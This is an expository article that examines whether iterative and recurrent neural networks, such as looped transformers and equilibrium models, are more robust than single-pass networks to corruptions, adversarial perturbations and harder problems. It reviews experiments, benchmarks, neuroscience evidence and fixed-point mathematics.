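# Iterative and recurrent neural networks as a route to robustness

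## Single-pass networks, iterative networks and kinds of robustness

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which training tunes until the outputs match known answers. Most networks that classify images are single-pass, or feedforward, which means an input goes once through a fixed sequence of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. An iterative network repeatedly applies one learned update to an internal state, then computes its answer from that state. The number of repetitions isn't fixed in advance, so the network can run longer on some inputs than on others. Some researchers hold that this repetition makes networks more robust, meaning that their answers stay correct when inputs are noisy, deliberately altered or harder than the training examples. To judge that claim, one must know how the two designs differ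 and which of several separate properties "robust" refers to.

### The update equation

In a single-pass network with $D$ layers, the input $x$ is the starting state, $h(0) = x$, and each layer rewrites it:

$$h(t+1) = f_t(h(t)), \qquad t = 0, \dots, D-1.$$

Every $f_t$ has its own parameters. A last function $g$, the readout, turns $h(D)$ into an answer, for instance a score for each class an image might belong to. The iterative network drops the subscript:

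$$h(t+1) = f(h(t), x), \qquad y = g(h(T)).$$

The network applies the same function $f$, with the same parameters, at every step, which is called weight sharing. It also receives the original input $x$ at every step, as the second argument of $f$, instead of only at the start. This is called input injection, or "recall" in some papers.

An example with single numbers shows why injection matters. Let $f(h, x) = h/2 + x$ and $x = 3$. Starting from 0, the states are 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on, approaching 6. At 6, another update changes nothing, so 6 is a fixed point, a state $h^*$ with $h^* = f(h^*, x)$. It is also an attractor, because the states approach it from other starting points too, such as 100. In general the fixed point is $2x$, so it changes with the input. Without injection, the input sets only the starting state and the update is $f(h) = h/2$, so the states approach 0 whatever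 the input.

Real networks without injection are less limited than this, but Labovich (2026) proved in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that a version of the defect remains. Under mild assumptions, and for almost all parameter settings, the fixed points of such a network form a countable set of isolated states. The input can then only select among end states that the parameters already determine. With injection, the fixed point can move as the input changes.

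### Families of iterative network

Recurrent convolutional networks are image classifiers whose layers slide small filters across a picture. Their lateral connections carry a layer's output back into the same layer at the next step. Networks with top-down feedback add connections from later layers to earlier ones, so a provisional guess about the object can change how the network processes the object's edges and textures. The primate visual cortex has both kinds of connection. In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) reviewed the possible functions of these connections.

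Equilibrium networks output the fixed point of their update. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) introduced them, using a root-finding algorithm to solve $f(h, x) - h = 0$ directly. The simplest solver, described in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025), starts from zero and repeats the update until the state changes by less than a chosen tolerance. Quasi-Newton and similar methods reach the fixed point faster.

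The transformer, the architecture behind present language models, is usually a stack of distinct blocks. A looped transformer replaces all or the middle of that stack with a shared block or group of blocks that runs several times. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) traces the development of this design from the Universal Transformer of 2019 to recent language models that do their extra computation on hidden states, the arrays of numbers a network computes internally. An ordinary language model that writes out intermediate reasoning, its "chain of thought", also loops in a sense, since each word it produces joins the input for the next pass through the same parameters. Its intermediate results must be discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), which Labovich considers a drawback of the method. A looped transformer carries forward hidden states instead.

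### Unrolling the loop

Suppose an iterative network runs for three steps. Its final state is

$$h(3) = f(f(f(h(0), x), x), x).$$

The three applications of $f$, laid end to end, form a three-layer single-pass network whose layers have identical parameters, with extra connections that carry $x$ to each layer. Any finite number of steps $T$ similarly gives a $T$-layer network. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte call this unrolling. They add that a single-pass network is also a recurrent network, one whose cyclic connections all have weight zero.

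Any function that a looped network computes in a fixed number of steps can therefore also be computed by a deep single-pass network. If a ten-step network classifies a foggy photograph correctly, so does the single-pass network made by unrolling it, because both compute the same function. Any advantage of looping must come from something other than the functions it can compute, and there are few candidates.

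An iterative network uses the same weights at every step, while a single-pass network usually has different weights in each layer. Sharing weights cuts the number of parameters and restricts the functions that training can find, which may help or hurt. The number of steps, $T$, can also vary after training, under a halting rule or by hand, whereas a single-pass network has no further layer to run. Both features permit forms of training that a stack of distinct layers does not. For example, the trainer can change the number of steps from batch to batch. In an equilibrium network, the trainer can compute gradients at the fixed point itself, which keeps memory use from growing with the number of steps. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that it otherwise does.

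A recurrent network also needs fewer parts, because it reuses the same ones at each step, while its unrolled equivalent may be too deep to fit in a brain or on a chip. That is a good reason to build recurrent hardware, but it doesn't directly affect robustness.

### What a fair comparison must match

A network that reuses its weights can do more computation without adding parameters. One block run twelve times uses as much computation as twelve distinct blocks of the same size but has only a twelfth of the parameters. Experimenters who match two networks on one of these quantities therefore usually leave the other unmatched, and which one they match can determine the result.

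In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe to train all their image classifiers on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Each network applied either one shared block twelve times or twelve distinct blocks once each. "Width" is the number of values that represent each patch of the image.

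| Matched quantity | One shared block, 12 steps | 12 distinct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, both at width 768 | 0.779 (8.6M parameters) | 0.789 (86.6M parameters) |
| Computation, both at width 384 | 0.681 (2.5M parameters) | 0.782 (22.0M parameters) |
| Parameters, at widths 768 and 240 | 0.779 (8.6M parameters) | 0.747 (about 8.8M parameters) |

The shared block is less accurate than the unshared alternative when both use the same amount of computation, by a little in the wide network and by a lot in the narrow one. It is more accurate when both have the same number of parameters, but it then also does more computation. These accuracies are for ordinary photographs, so they don't measure robustness, but they show how a paper could report either result from the same architecture.

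Comparing a looped model with two baselines is better than comparing it with one. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped language model with two unlooped models trained on the same data. One has the same number of parameters (1.4 billion), and the other is larger (3.9 billion) and matches the looped model's computation at three loop steps. Because training always runs four steps, the looped model still uses about four times as much training computation per token as the small baseline and 1.4 times as much as the large one. A comparison therefore has to match computation both in training and at inference, or at least state both.

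The number of test-time steps needs the same care, because running every model for the same number of steps can favour those trained with more. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) compares models that split 24 layer applications into four passes through six layers, two through twelve, or one through twenty-four. When every model ran for 32 passes, the scores on a circuit task were 0.907, 0.838 and 0.490. But 32 passes is eight times what the four-pass model was trained with and thirty-two times what the one-pass model was trained with. When each model ran for eight times its own number of training passes, which also equalised the computation, the scores were 0.907, 0.918 and 0.828, with no statistically detectable difference between them.

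In a comparable result from vision, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent classifier that stopped once its confidence reached a threshold. When the threshold was set so that the classifier used as much computation on average as a given single-pass network, the two were about equally accurate. The recurrent network's advantage was that it could replace several single-pass networks of different sizes.

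The last things to match are the training data and the augmentation, meaning the altered copies of training images that many recipes add. These can have a larger effect than any architectural change. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) kept one standard single-pass architecture and varied only its training. Accuracy on a benchmark of corrupted photographs was 74.5% with ordinary training and 85.0% when half the images in each batch carried random Gaussian noise. If an iterative network is trained with noise and the single-pass network it is compared with is not, a ten-point difference in accuracy may have nothing to do with iteration.

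### Robustness to common corruptions

A common corruption is a change that nobody chose in order to fool the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard tests. They took 15 corruption types from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression) and applied each at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of a test set. ImageNet-C is the result for ImageNet. CIFAR-10-C is the companion for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Write $N$ for the whole network, loop and readout included, and $c$ for a corruption drawn from the set $C$. The quantity of interest is an average:

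$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P\big(N(c(x)) = y\big)\,\big].$$

The usual score on CIFAR-10-C is mean accuracy over all corruption types and severities. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), also uses this score. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only the highest severity, following several earlier works, so CIFAR-10-C results from two papers may come from tests of quite different difficulty. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error on each corruption type by the error of AlexNet, an early deep classifier, and average the 15 ratios to get the mean corruption error.

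They also offer a relative version, which first subtracts the error on clean images. ResNet-50, a much later network than AlexNet, has a mean corruption error of 76.7, while AlexNet has 100 by construction. On the relative measure, they found almost no progress between the two generations. The later network did better on corrupted images mainly because it did better on all images. An iterative network with higher clean accuracy than its baseline could do better on corrupted images for the same reason.

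Networks should not be trained on the benchmark's corruptions, but some overlap occurs because Gaussian noise, one of the 15 types, is also a popular augmentation. Researchers often test small experimental networks on CIFAR-10-C, which uses 32-by-32 images. An earlier version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), warns that results on images of this size do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

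### Robustness to adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that somebody, or some algorithm, has chosen to make the model err. The average over corruptions gives way to a maximum over every permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(N(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and $\varepsilon$ is the size bound. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no single pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 under $\ell_2$, so an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift each colour value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*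 (2017) turned the formula into a training method, now called adversarial training, which finds a damaging $\delta$ for each training image and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every permitted $\delta$. Nobody can compute it exactly for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack instead. The attack typically uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to change the input in a direction that increases the loss, trims the change back to the permitted size, and repeats. If the attack finds no error, there may be none, or the attack may have been too weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Random sampling is no substitute for an attack because it can easily miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini,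 Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

A robustness test also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the parameters and the whole inference procedure, which for an iterative network includes the loop and its halting rule. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should assume a white-box attacker, because a defence that withstands one also withstands weaker attackers, while the reverse does not hold. They also warn of gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail even though damaging perturbations still exist. Partly for this reason, RobustBench excludes classifiers that run an optimisation loop at inference, so some iterative designs have no standard score.

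### Robustness to harder problems

The remaining kind of robustness is to problems larger or harder than those in training. Labovich trained small looped transformers on 32-bit strings to compute prefix sums, a running tally of the bits, and tested them on 512-bit strings. He also trained networks on easier sudoku and chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones. The score is accuracy on the hard set, which experimenters can record as they increase the number of steps beyond the most used in training. Accuracy may rise, level off or fall, and researchers call a fall overthinking. Tasks share no common scale of difficulty, so results on strings and sudoku are hard to compare.

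### Why success at one does not carry over

A network can do well on average over random corruptions and still misclassify some point close to almost every image, and an attacker needs only one such point. Fog or strong blur changes an image's pixels by much more than the usual adversarial bound of 8/255, so robustness within that bound does not guarantee robustness to fog or blur. Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training with a bound of 1/255 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 74.5% with ordinary training to 82.7%. Training with the usual 8/255 bound gave 73.8%, because it lowered accuracy on clean images and accuracy on corrupted images fell with it. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also found that adversarial training can sharply lower accuracy under corruption, especially fog and changes of contrast.

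Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) went further in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluding that the two are independent. That seems too strong, given the gain at 1/255. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a score on one kind of robustness cannot stand in for a score on the other.

Solving harder problems differs even more from resisting noise and adversarial changes. Those changes don't alter the correct answer, so the network has to keep its output the same when the input changes. A 512-bit string has a different answer from any 32-bit string, and computing it may take more sequential work. Extra steps could do that work without making the network any harder to fool.

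## The argument that harder inputs should get more steps

Advocates of iterative networks want a network to compute for longer on inputs that are harder to classify, much as a person looks longer at a shape in fog. For this to make networks robust, five things have to be true:

1. Some inputs need more sequential computation than others, meaning more operations that must wait for the results of earlier ones.
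2. Corrupted and adversarially perturbed inputs are among them.
3. Extra steps move the network's state towards the right answer.
4. The network can tell when it needs more steps.
5. An attacker cannot steer the extra steps as easily as a single pass.

### What would confirm or refute each premise

Tracing a line illustrates premise 1. For example, a network might have to decide whether two dots lie on the same line in a tangle of lines, when each step can pass a mark only from one pixel to the next. Dots 10 pixels apart along the line need 10 steps and dots 40 pixels apart need 40, because no pixel can receive the mark before its neighbour has it. The premise would be false for a task if a small, fixed number of steps did equally well on every input.

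Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. A blurred photograph has lost detail that more computation can only estimate. An adversarial image often looks unchanged to a person, so it may be hard only for a particular network. Plotting accuracy against the number of steps for clean and altered images would test the premise. Altered images benefit from more steps than clean ones if accuracy on them keeps rising after accuracy on clean images has levelled off, but not if both level off at the same step.

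Premise 3 concerns a single trained network whose answer is read out after each step. It holds if extra steps correct more answers than they spoil. Showing that a looped network beats a single-pass network doesn't establish this, because training might have made the looped network better already at its first readout.

For premise 4, the comparison is between a halting rule and an even split of the same total number of steps over all inputs. The recurrent classifier that van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its class probabilities, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. But they note that slightly altering an image can make a single-pass network misclassify it with high confidence. If an attacker can do the same to an iterative network, a halting rule based on confidence will stop immediately with the wrong answer.

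Testing premise 5 requires a white-box attack designed separately for each number of steps. The premise gains support if robust accuracy under these attacks rises with the number of steps, and fails if it stays flat or falls. One reason to doubt the premise before testing it is that input injection lets the perturbation act on every update.

Robustness to harder problems requires only premises 1 and 3, because nobody has altered the input. Robustness to common corruptions also requires premise 2, and robustness to adversarial perturbations requires premise 5 as well. Premise 4 is needed only if the network chooses its own number of steps. An experimenter could instead run every input for the largest number of steps, which takes more compute, as long as the extra steps don't worsen the results on easy inputs. But a network that runs for the same number of steps on every input can be unrolled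 into an equivalent deep single-pass network. Without premise 4, then, the argument supports using more depth but not varying the depth between inputs.

### The case from biological vision

Much of the argument's appeal comes from neuroscience. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte consider the evidence for recurrent computation in primate visual cortex unequivocal, but the purpose of the lateral and top-down connections is still an open question. These connections could do auxiliary work, such as adjusting the strength of signals or directing attention, while a single forward sweep handles recognition. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte argue instead that a recurrent algorithm is a fundamentally better way to interpret an image.

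They call the central idea iterative inference. The network starts with a rough guess about what caused the image and improves it at each step. Guesses that exclude each other compete, while compatible ones strengthen each other. For example, when an outline is partly hidden, the network can first join the pairs of edges that most clearly belong together, then use the joined pieces as context for fainter edges. If iterative inference works as described, it provides a mechanism for premise 3 that applies to a still image.

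A more ambitious version uses a generative model, which predicts what the image should look like if a guess about its cause is right. The network compares the prediction with the actual image and revises the guess. A single-pass network has to learn the reverse mapping, from image to cause, and its error relative to the best solution that iteration could find is the amortization gap. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte suggest that generative models may also resist perturbations. An ordinary classifier can rely on a subtle feature that separates the training classes but explains little of the image, whereas such a feature is less useful to a model that has to account for the whole image. They cite two recurrent networks of this kind that were more robust to adversarial perturbations, though both were simple networks on easy tasks. The robustness could also come mostly from the generative model rather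 than the repetition.

They also point out a weakness in how researchers usually train recurrent networks. The standard method unrolls the network and corrects its output only at chosen steps, for instance after exactly ten. This does not guarantee good behaviour at step eleven, and the network may give the right answer at step ten and drift away from it immediately afterwards. Training therefore has to produce Premise 3, because weight sharing alone does not ensure it.

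### Late responses to hard images in monkeys

The neural evidence in their review includes an experiment on two macaque monkeys. The experimenters showed them 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, many of them cluttered, partly hidden or seen from odd angles. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds (ms), and the monkeys then chose which of two objects they had seen. The experimenters compared the monkeys with AlexNet image by image and picked out 266 "challenge" images, on which the monkeys did much better than the network, and 149 control images, on which the monkeys and the network did about equally well.

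They also recorded activity at 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that carries information about object identity. For each 10 ms slice of activity, they trained a simple decoder to identify the object, and noted when it became as accurate as the monkeys. This took a median of 115 ms after the picture appeared for control images and 145 ms for challenge images. Neurons began responding to both sets at the same time, so a late-arriving signal doesn't explain the 30 ms delay. AlexNet's features predicted about 44% of the explainable variation in the early responses, but less than 20% in the late ones.

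This supports premise 1, and it supports premise 2 for clutter and occlusion. Eye movements probably don't explain the delay, because the monkeys had to hold their gaze on one point and each picture was brief. The delay also appeared when the monkeys looked at the pictures without a task. But this evidence comes from timing. The experimenters did not switch off any recurrent connections, and they called for experiments that would.

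Another of their results makes it harder to attribute the monkeys' advantage over AlexNet to recurrence itself. Single-pass networks with more than 20 layers and a shallow recurrent network both predicted the late responses better than eight-layer single-pass networks did. The deeper networks also left fewer challenge images unsolved. The experimenters took this to mean that extra layers and recurrence serve partly the same function. The monkeys' advantage is thus evidence for more sequential processing, which a deeper single-pass network can also provide.

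*Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* offers a theoretical account that fits this pattern. Recurrent processing, it proposes, matters mainly when objects are occluded or otherwise degraded, while a largely feedforward process may handle most recognition of clear objects. If so, the brain does something like what premise 4 asks of a network, but none of this evidence involves an attacker.

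### Adversarial images shown briefly to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial images made for networks also mislead people who have little time to look. They created perturbations that fooled ten single-pass networks at once, because these transfer better to a system the attacker cannot inspect. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the image toward its edges, as the eye does. The perturbations were large enough to notice, shifting pixel values by up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, four times the usual bound for CIFAR-10.

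Thirty-eight people took part. Each picture appeared for 63 ms (71 ms in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 ms each. This backward masking is thought to interrupt recurrent processing while leaving the first forward sweep intact. The participant then pressed one of two buttons, for instance "cat" or "dog". Some pictures were clean and some had a perturbation towards the wrong answer. A third set had the same kind of perturbation flipped upside down, to check whether any effect came only from degrading the picture.

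| Pictures | Participants | Less accurate on adversarial than on clean pictures | Less accurate on adversarial than on flipped-perturbation pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Many participants saw more than one group of pictures. The comparison with flipped perturbations is more informative, and in it the effect appeared in 63% to 72% of participants. Averaged over all trials, the difference was highly significant for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). In a further test, neither answer was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance in all three groups, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures unclear.

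The experiment shows that hurried people are somewhat vulnerable to these images. The argument for recurrence also requires that people with more time are not, which Elsayed and colleagues barely tested. They did not vary the viewing time in the laboratory. They judged that unhurried viewers see the true class by looking at the images themselves and from an email survey in which 13 people saw one perturbed spider. They also show a perturbed cat that looks like a dog even on long inspection, but they chose it because it already resembled a dog, and they say typical images in the experiment didn't fool unhurried viewers.

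They give two explanations for the difference they believe exists. Unhurried people may be more robust because of their lateral and top-down connections, which would support premise 5. Or they may be just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations, since the ones tested were made to fool single-pass networks and might not transfer to a recurrent system. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need an attack designed for the unhurried brain, but nobody can compute gradients through a brain. People have faced only the equivalent of a black-box transfer attack, which is much weaker than a white-box one.

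Later work casts doubt on treating human vision as proof that robust vision is possible. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reported that small perturbations influence people too. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often anticipate which label a machine will give to an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reported, however, that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and response options. The dispute is about whether people and machines respond to the same features, and neither position shows that recurrence protects people.

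### From brains to machines

Even if longer viewing does protect people, recurrence may not be the reason. In 63 ms a person cannot move their eyes to inspect another part of the picture, and has little time to shift attention. Elsayed and colleagues kept exposures short partly to make human viewing more like a network's single look at a static image. Their design therefore removes several differences between people and networks at once, so it cannot identify which of them matters.

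*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) discusses the same ambiguity for a different kind of difficulty. People recognised oddly posed objects less well after 40 ms of viewing than after 150 ms, and the paper offers three explanations, which can overlap. People may need time to accumulate evidence, recurrent circuits may need time to work, or the eyes may need to move between several parts of the object.

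Each explanation has different implications for network design. If eye movements are responsible, the network needs new high-resolution views of the image, which repeated updates to a hidden state don't supply. If people benefit from averaging noisy signals over time, a network gains nothing from doing the same, because it reads the same exact pixel values at every step. Attention does depend on recurrent connections, but van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that if feedback merely strengthens some features and weakens others, two sweeps are enough, one down and one up, and the core of recognition could still be feedforward. The brain is evidence for the loops in iterative networks only if its recurrent circuits improve its interpretation of the image over many cycles.

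One can also test the inference by building recurrent and single-pass networks and comparing them. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, compared 15 networks with human participants at recognizing objects that were in clutter, partly hidden or otherwise degraded, conditions that earlier work had linked to recurrence. They added deeper single-pass networks with roughly as many parameters as particular recurrent ones. Accuracy rose with model size, and architecture seemed to make no difference, even on the more challenging images. Recurrence brought networks closer to human accuracy, but no more than extra layers did. Larger recurrent networks also matched people's confusions between categories less well than smaller ones did, while single-pass networks showed no such decline with size.

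This is a reason to doubt that recurrent connections make a network more robust than a single-pass network of similar size. Brains, which have limited room for layers, may still use recurrence to handle difficult images.

### Refinement in single-pass networks

Another objection is that some single-pass networks already refine their answers step by step. In a residual network, such as ResNet-50, each block of layers adds a correction to the state it receives:

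$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i).$$

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, showed why these corrections tend to act as refinements. When the correction is small, the loss $L$ after the block is approximately

$$L(h_i + F_i(h_i)) \approx L(h_i) + F_i(h_i) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}.$$

Training lowers the loss, so it favours corrections that make the last term negative, meaning those that point broadly against the gradient. Each block then acts roughly like one step of gradient descent on the hidden state, although it has its own parameters.

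Their measurements on CIFAR-10 agreed with this. On average, the corrections pointed against the gradient, most strongly in the later blocks. In networks that kept one image resolution for ten blocks at a time, removing an early block ruined accuracy, whereas removing most later blocks changed it little. The early blocks build a representation and the later ones adjust it, mainly by correcting images that lie close to the boundary between two classes.

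Ordinary residual networks refine their features and are still easy to fool, so refinement alone cannot make a network robust. The derivation also shows a limit of premise 3. During training, the loss depends on the correct label, but at test time the network has no label and can only apply the corrections it learned. On an unfamiliar or adversarial image, those corrections can lead towards the wrong class.

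A residual network has a fixed depth, so it applies the same blocks to a clear photograph and a foggy one, and cannot continue if its answer is still uncertain. Jastrzębski and colleagues repeated the last block of a trained 110-layer network for 20 extra steps. The values in the network exploded until they scaled down the block's output. With scaling, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but only about 51 of the 10,000 test images were borderline, so the gain was around five images. The loss on the whole test set increased, which suggests that repeating a block trained to run once does not necessarily improve the network's answers.

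Sharing weights during training was also difficult. A network that reused its later blocks fitted the training images but did worse on new ones than an unshared network with as many parameters. Giving each step its own normalisation, the operation that rescales values inside the network, fixed this. Test error was then 6.62% with about 570,000 parameters, compared with 6.99% for an unshared network of similar size and 6.13% for an unshared one with the same depth and three times the parameters. These errors are on clean images, so they do not show whether repetition adds robustness.

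### The 2026 case for adaptive depth

Renee Ge and Qianli Liao, writing for Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, give a recent version of the argument in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (2026). They object that a standard transformer uses the same number of layers for "what's 2+2" as for a 30-by-30 maze, and that adding layers increases the computation for both. They propose treating depth as time. The network applies one block repeatedly to improve a hidden state, and can in principle repeat it more times for harder problems. They describe this as following from the refinement that Jastrzębski and colleagues found in residual networks.

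Ge and Liao's main example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025, which has 27 million parameters and alternates between a fast module and a slow one. After training on about 1,000 examples, it solved difficult sudokus reliably and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 34.5% for the early-2025 language model o3-mini-high. A version without the two-module hierarchy did about equally well on sudoku, so they attribute the performance to repeated refinement. They also report that a simpler model got much worse on sudoku without connections that carry its initial state into each repetition. These connections play a role similar to input injection.

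These results bear on premises 1 and 3, and only for harder problems. Ge and Liao report no tests on corrupted or adversarial inputs. They say that running a fixed number of refinement steps helps, so the results don't depend on the network stopping at the right time. Repetition also doesn't account for all the improvement. In a related model with 7 million parameters, replacing attention with a simpler way of mixing information between sudoku cells raised accuracy from roughly 75% to 87%. Ge and Liao think larger batches and longer training probably mattered more than most architectural details.

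Their account also differs from the vision-based one on how the network's state should change over time. Ge and Liao argue that a plain recurrent network that settles into a fixed point too early is useless for reasoning, because further steps change nothing. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte want a visual network to settle into an attractor that represents the image and stay there. Settling quickly may help a network resist noise, but the network may stop changing before it has solved a long maze. If it keeps revising its state, it may reach the end of the maze, but it has more opportunities to amplify an error.

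## What repeated updates do to an error in the input

Premise 3 in the argument for adaptive depth says that extra steps move a network's state towards the right answer. When the input contains an error, the updates therefore have to shrink its effect relative to the rest of the state. The simplest loop that can show whether they do so has a single number as its state:

$$h(t+1) = a\,h(t) + b\,x, \qquad |a| < 1.$$

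Suppose two runs have the same input but starting states that differ by $e$. The input terms cancel, so after $t$ steps the states differ by $a^t e$. With $a = 0.5$, a starting difference of 1 falls below 0.001 in ten steps.

Now let both runs start from zero, while one has the input $x$ and the other $x + d$. Every step injects the error again, and after $t$ steps the states differ by

$$b\,d\,(1 + a + \dots + a^{t-1}) = b\,d\,\frac{1-a^t}{1-a} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{b\,d}{1-a}.$$

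Repeating the update scales the error and the state by the same factor, so the relative error does not change. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$ and $d = 0.1$, the error is 0.1 after one step, then 0.15 and 0.175, and it approaches 0.2. For $x = 3$, the state grows from 3 after one step to 6 in the limit, so the error is always one thirtieth of the state. A negative $a$ shrinks both. With $a = -0.5$, the error goes from 0.1 after one step to about 0.067 in the limit, and the state goes from 3 to 2.

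A linear loop with several numbers in its state can do a little better. Suppose the state has two components, with $a = 0.9$ in the first, $a = 0$ in the second, and $b = 1$ in both. At the fixed point, the loop has multiplied the first component of the input by 10 and the second by 1. If the useful signal is all in the first component and a random error is spread evenly over both, the half of the error in the second component becomes small compared with the signal. An attacker would put the whole error into the first component, where it grows as much as the signal. A single layer that multiplies the two components by 10 and 1 would give the same result.

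### How far the fixed point moves

Near a fixed point, a smooth nonlinear update behaves much like a linear one. Differentiating $h^* = f(h^*, x)$ with respect to $x$ and solving for the change in $h^*$ gives the implicit derivative:

$$\frac{dh^*}{dx} = \Big(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

The matrix $\partial f/\partial h$ takes the place of $a$, and $\partial f/\partial x$ takes the place of $b$. Labovich proves that, as a looped network with input injection settles, the sensitivity of its state to the input approaches the value this substitution gives, provided every eigenvalue of $\partial f/\partial h$ at the fixed point is smaller than 1 in size. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector without turning it.) Under the same condition, the sensitivity to the starting state goes to zero. Once the loop has settled, a small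 error in the starting state therefore no longer affects its state, but an error in the input still does.

His measurements suggest how large the remaining effect could be. In small looped transformers trained on sudoku, the largest eigenvalue at the fixed points they reached had a magnitude between 0.89 and 0.97. If that eigenvalue is positive, the factor $1/(1-\lambda)$ is between 9 and 33. The part of an injected error along the eigenvector's direction would grow by that factor, as would any signal along it.

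A bound that holds everywhere, and not just near one fixed point, uses Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. If $f$ has constant $L_h < 1$ with respect to the state and $L_x$ with respect to the input, then

$$\|h^*(x) - h^*(x')\| \le \frac{L_x}{1 - L_h}\,\|x - x'\|.$$

An update with $L_h < 1$ is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point for each input, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting state.

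Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, redesigned an equilibrium network for images so that its update is a contraction. A residual connection raises the bound on the Lipschitz constant to $1 + L$ when the layer alone has constant $L$, so they replaced its sum with a weighted average. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation in the normalisation layers, because that division can greatly magnify differences when the deviation is close to zero. The network ran up to 4.75 times faster on CIFAR-10, with a small loss of accuracy. But their calculation limits only $L_h$ and leaves out how the update processes the image, so it guarantees that the network converges but sets no useful limit on how far an altered image can move the fixed point.

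### Input at the start or at every step

In a network without input injection, which Labovich calls autonomous, an error in the input is only an error in the starting state, and a settling loop removes it. The one-number loop with $b = 0$ also removes the input itself.

A nonlinear autonomous network can keep some information about its input, because the input can still determine which of several attractors the network reaches. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states from which repeated updates lead to it. Two inputs in the same basin end at the same state, so an error disappears completely if the corrupted input is in the same basin as the correct one.

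The choice of basin is hard to learn. Inside a basin, small changes to the input don't affect the final state, so the derivative of the final state with respect to the input falls exponentially to zero and provides almost no training signal. If an eigenvalue is larger than 1 in size, the derivative need not vanish, but nearby states move away from the fixed point, so the network almost never reaches it. The vanishing derivative could also make a robustness test misleading through gradient masking. A gradient-based attack would have almost no slope to follow, even if a slightly larger change would put the input in a wrong basin.

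In Labovich's experiments on harder problems, networks with injection did much better than networks without it. He trained both kinds with several normalisation schemes and learning rates, using ten random seeds for each, and ran them for 500 steps at test time. An answer counted only if it was completely correct.

| Task | Best autonomous network | Best network with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums, 512 bits | 0% | 99.9% |
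| Harder sudoku | 8.5% | 34.7% |
| Harder chess puzzles | 17.2% | 41.3% |

The best autonomous networks solved 95% of unseen 32-bit prefix sums, so they had learned the task at the training length. A longer string gives the network a larger state with different fixed points, and Labovich argues that basins of attraction learned at one size mostly don't carry over to another.

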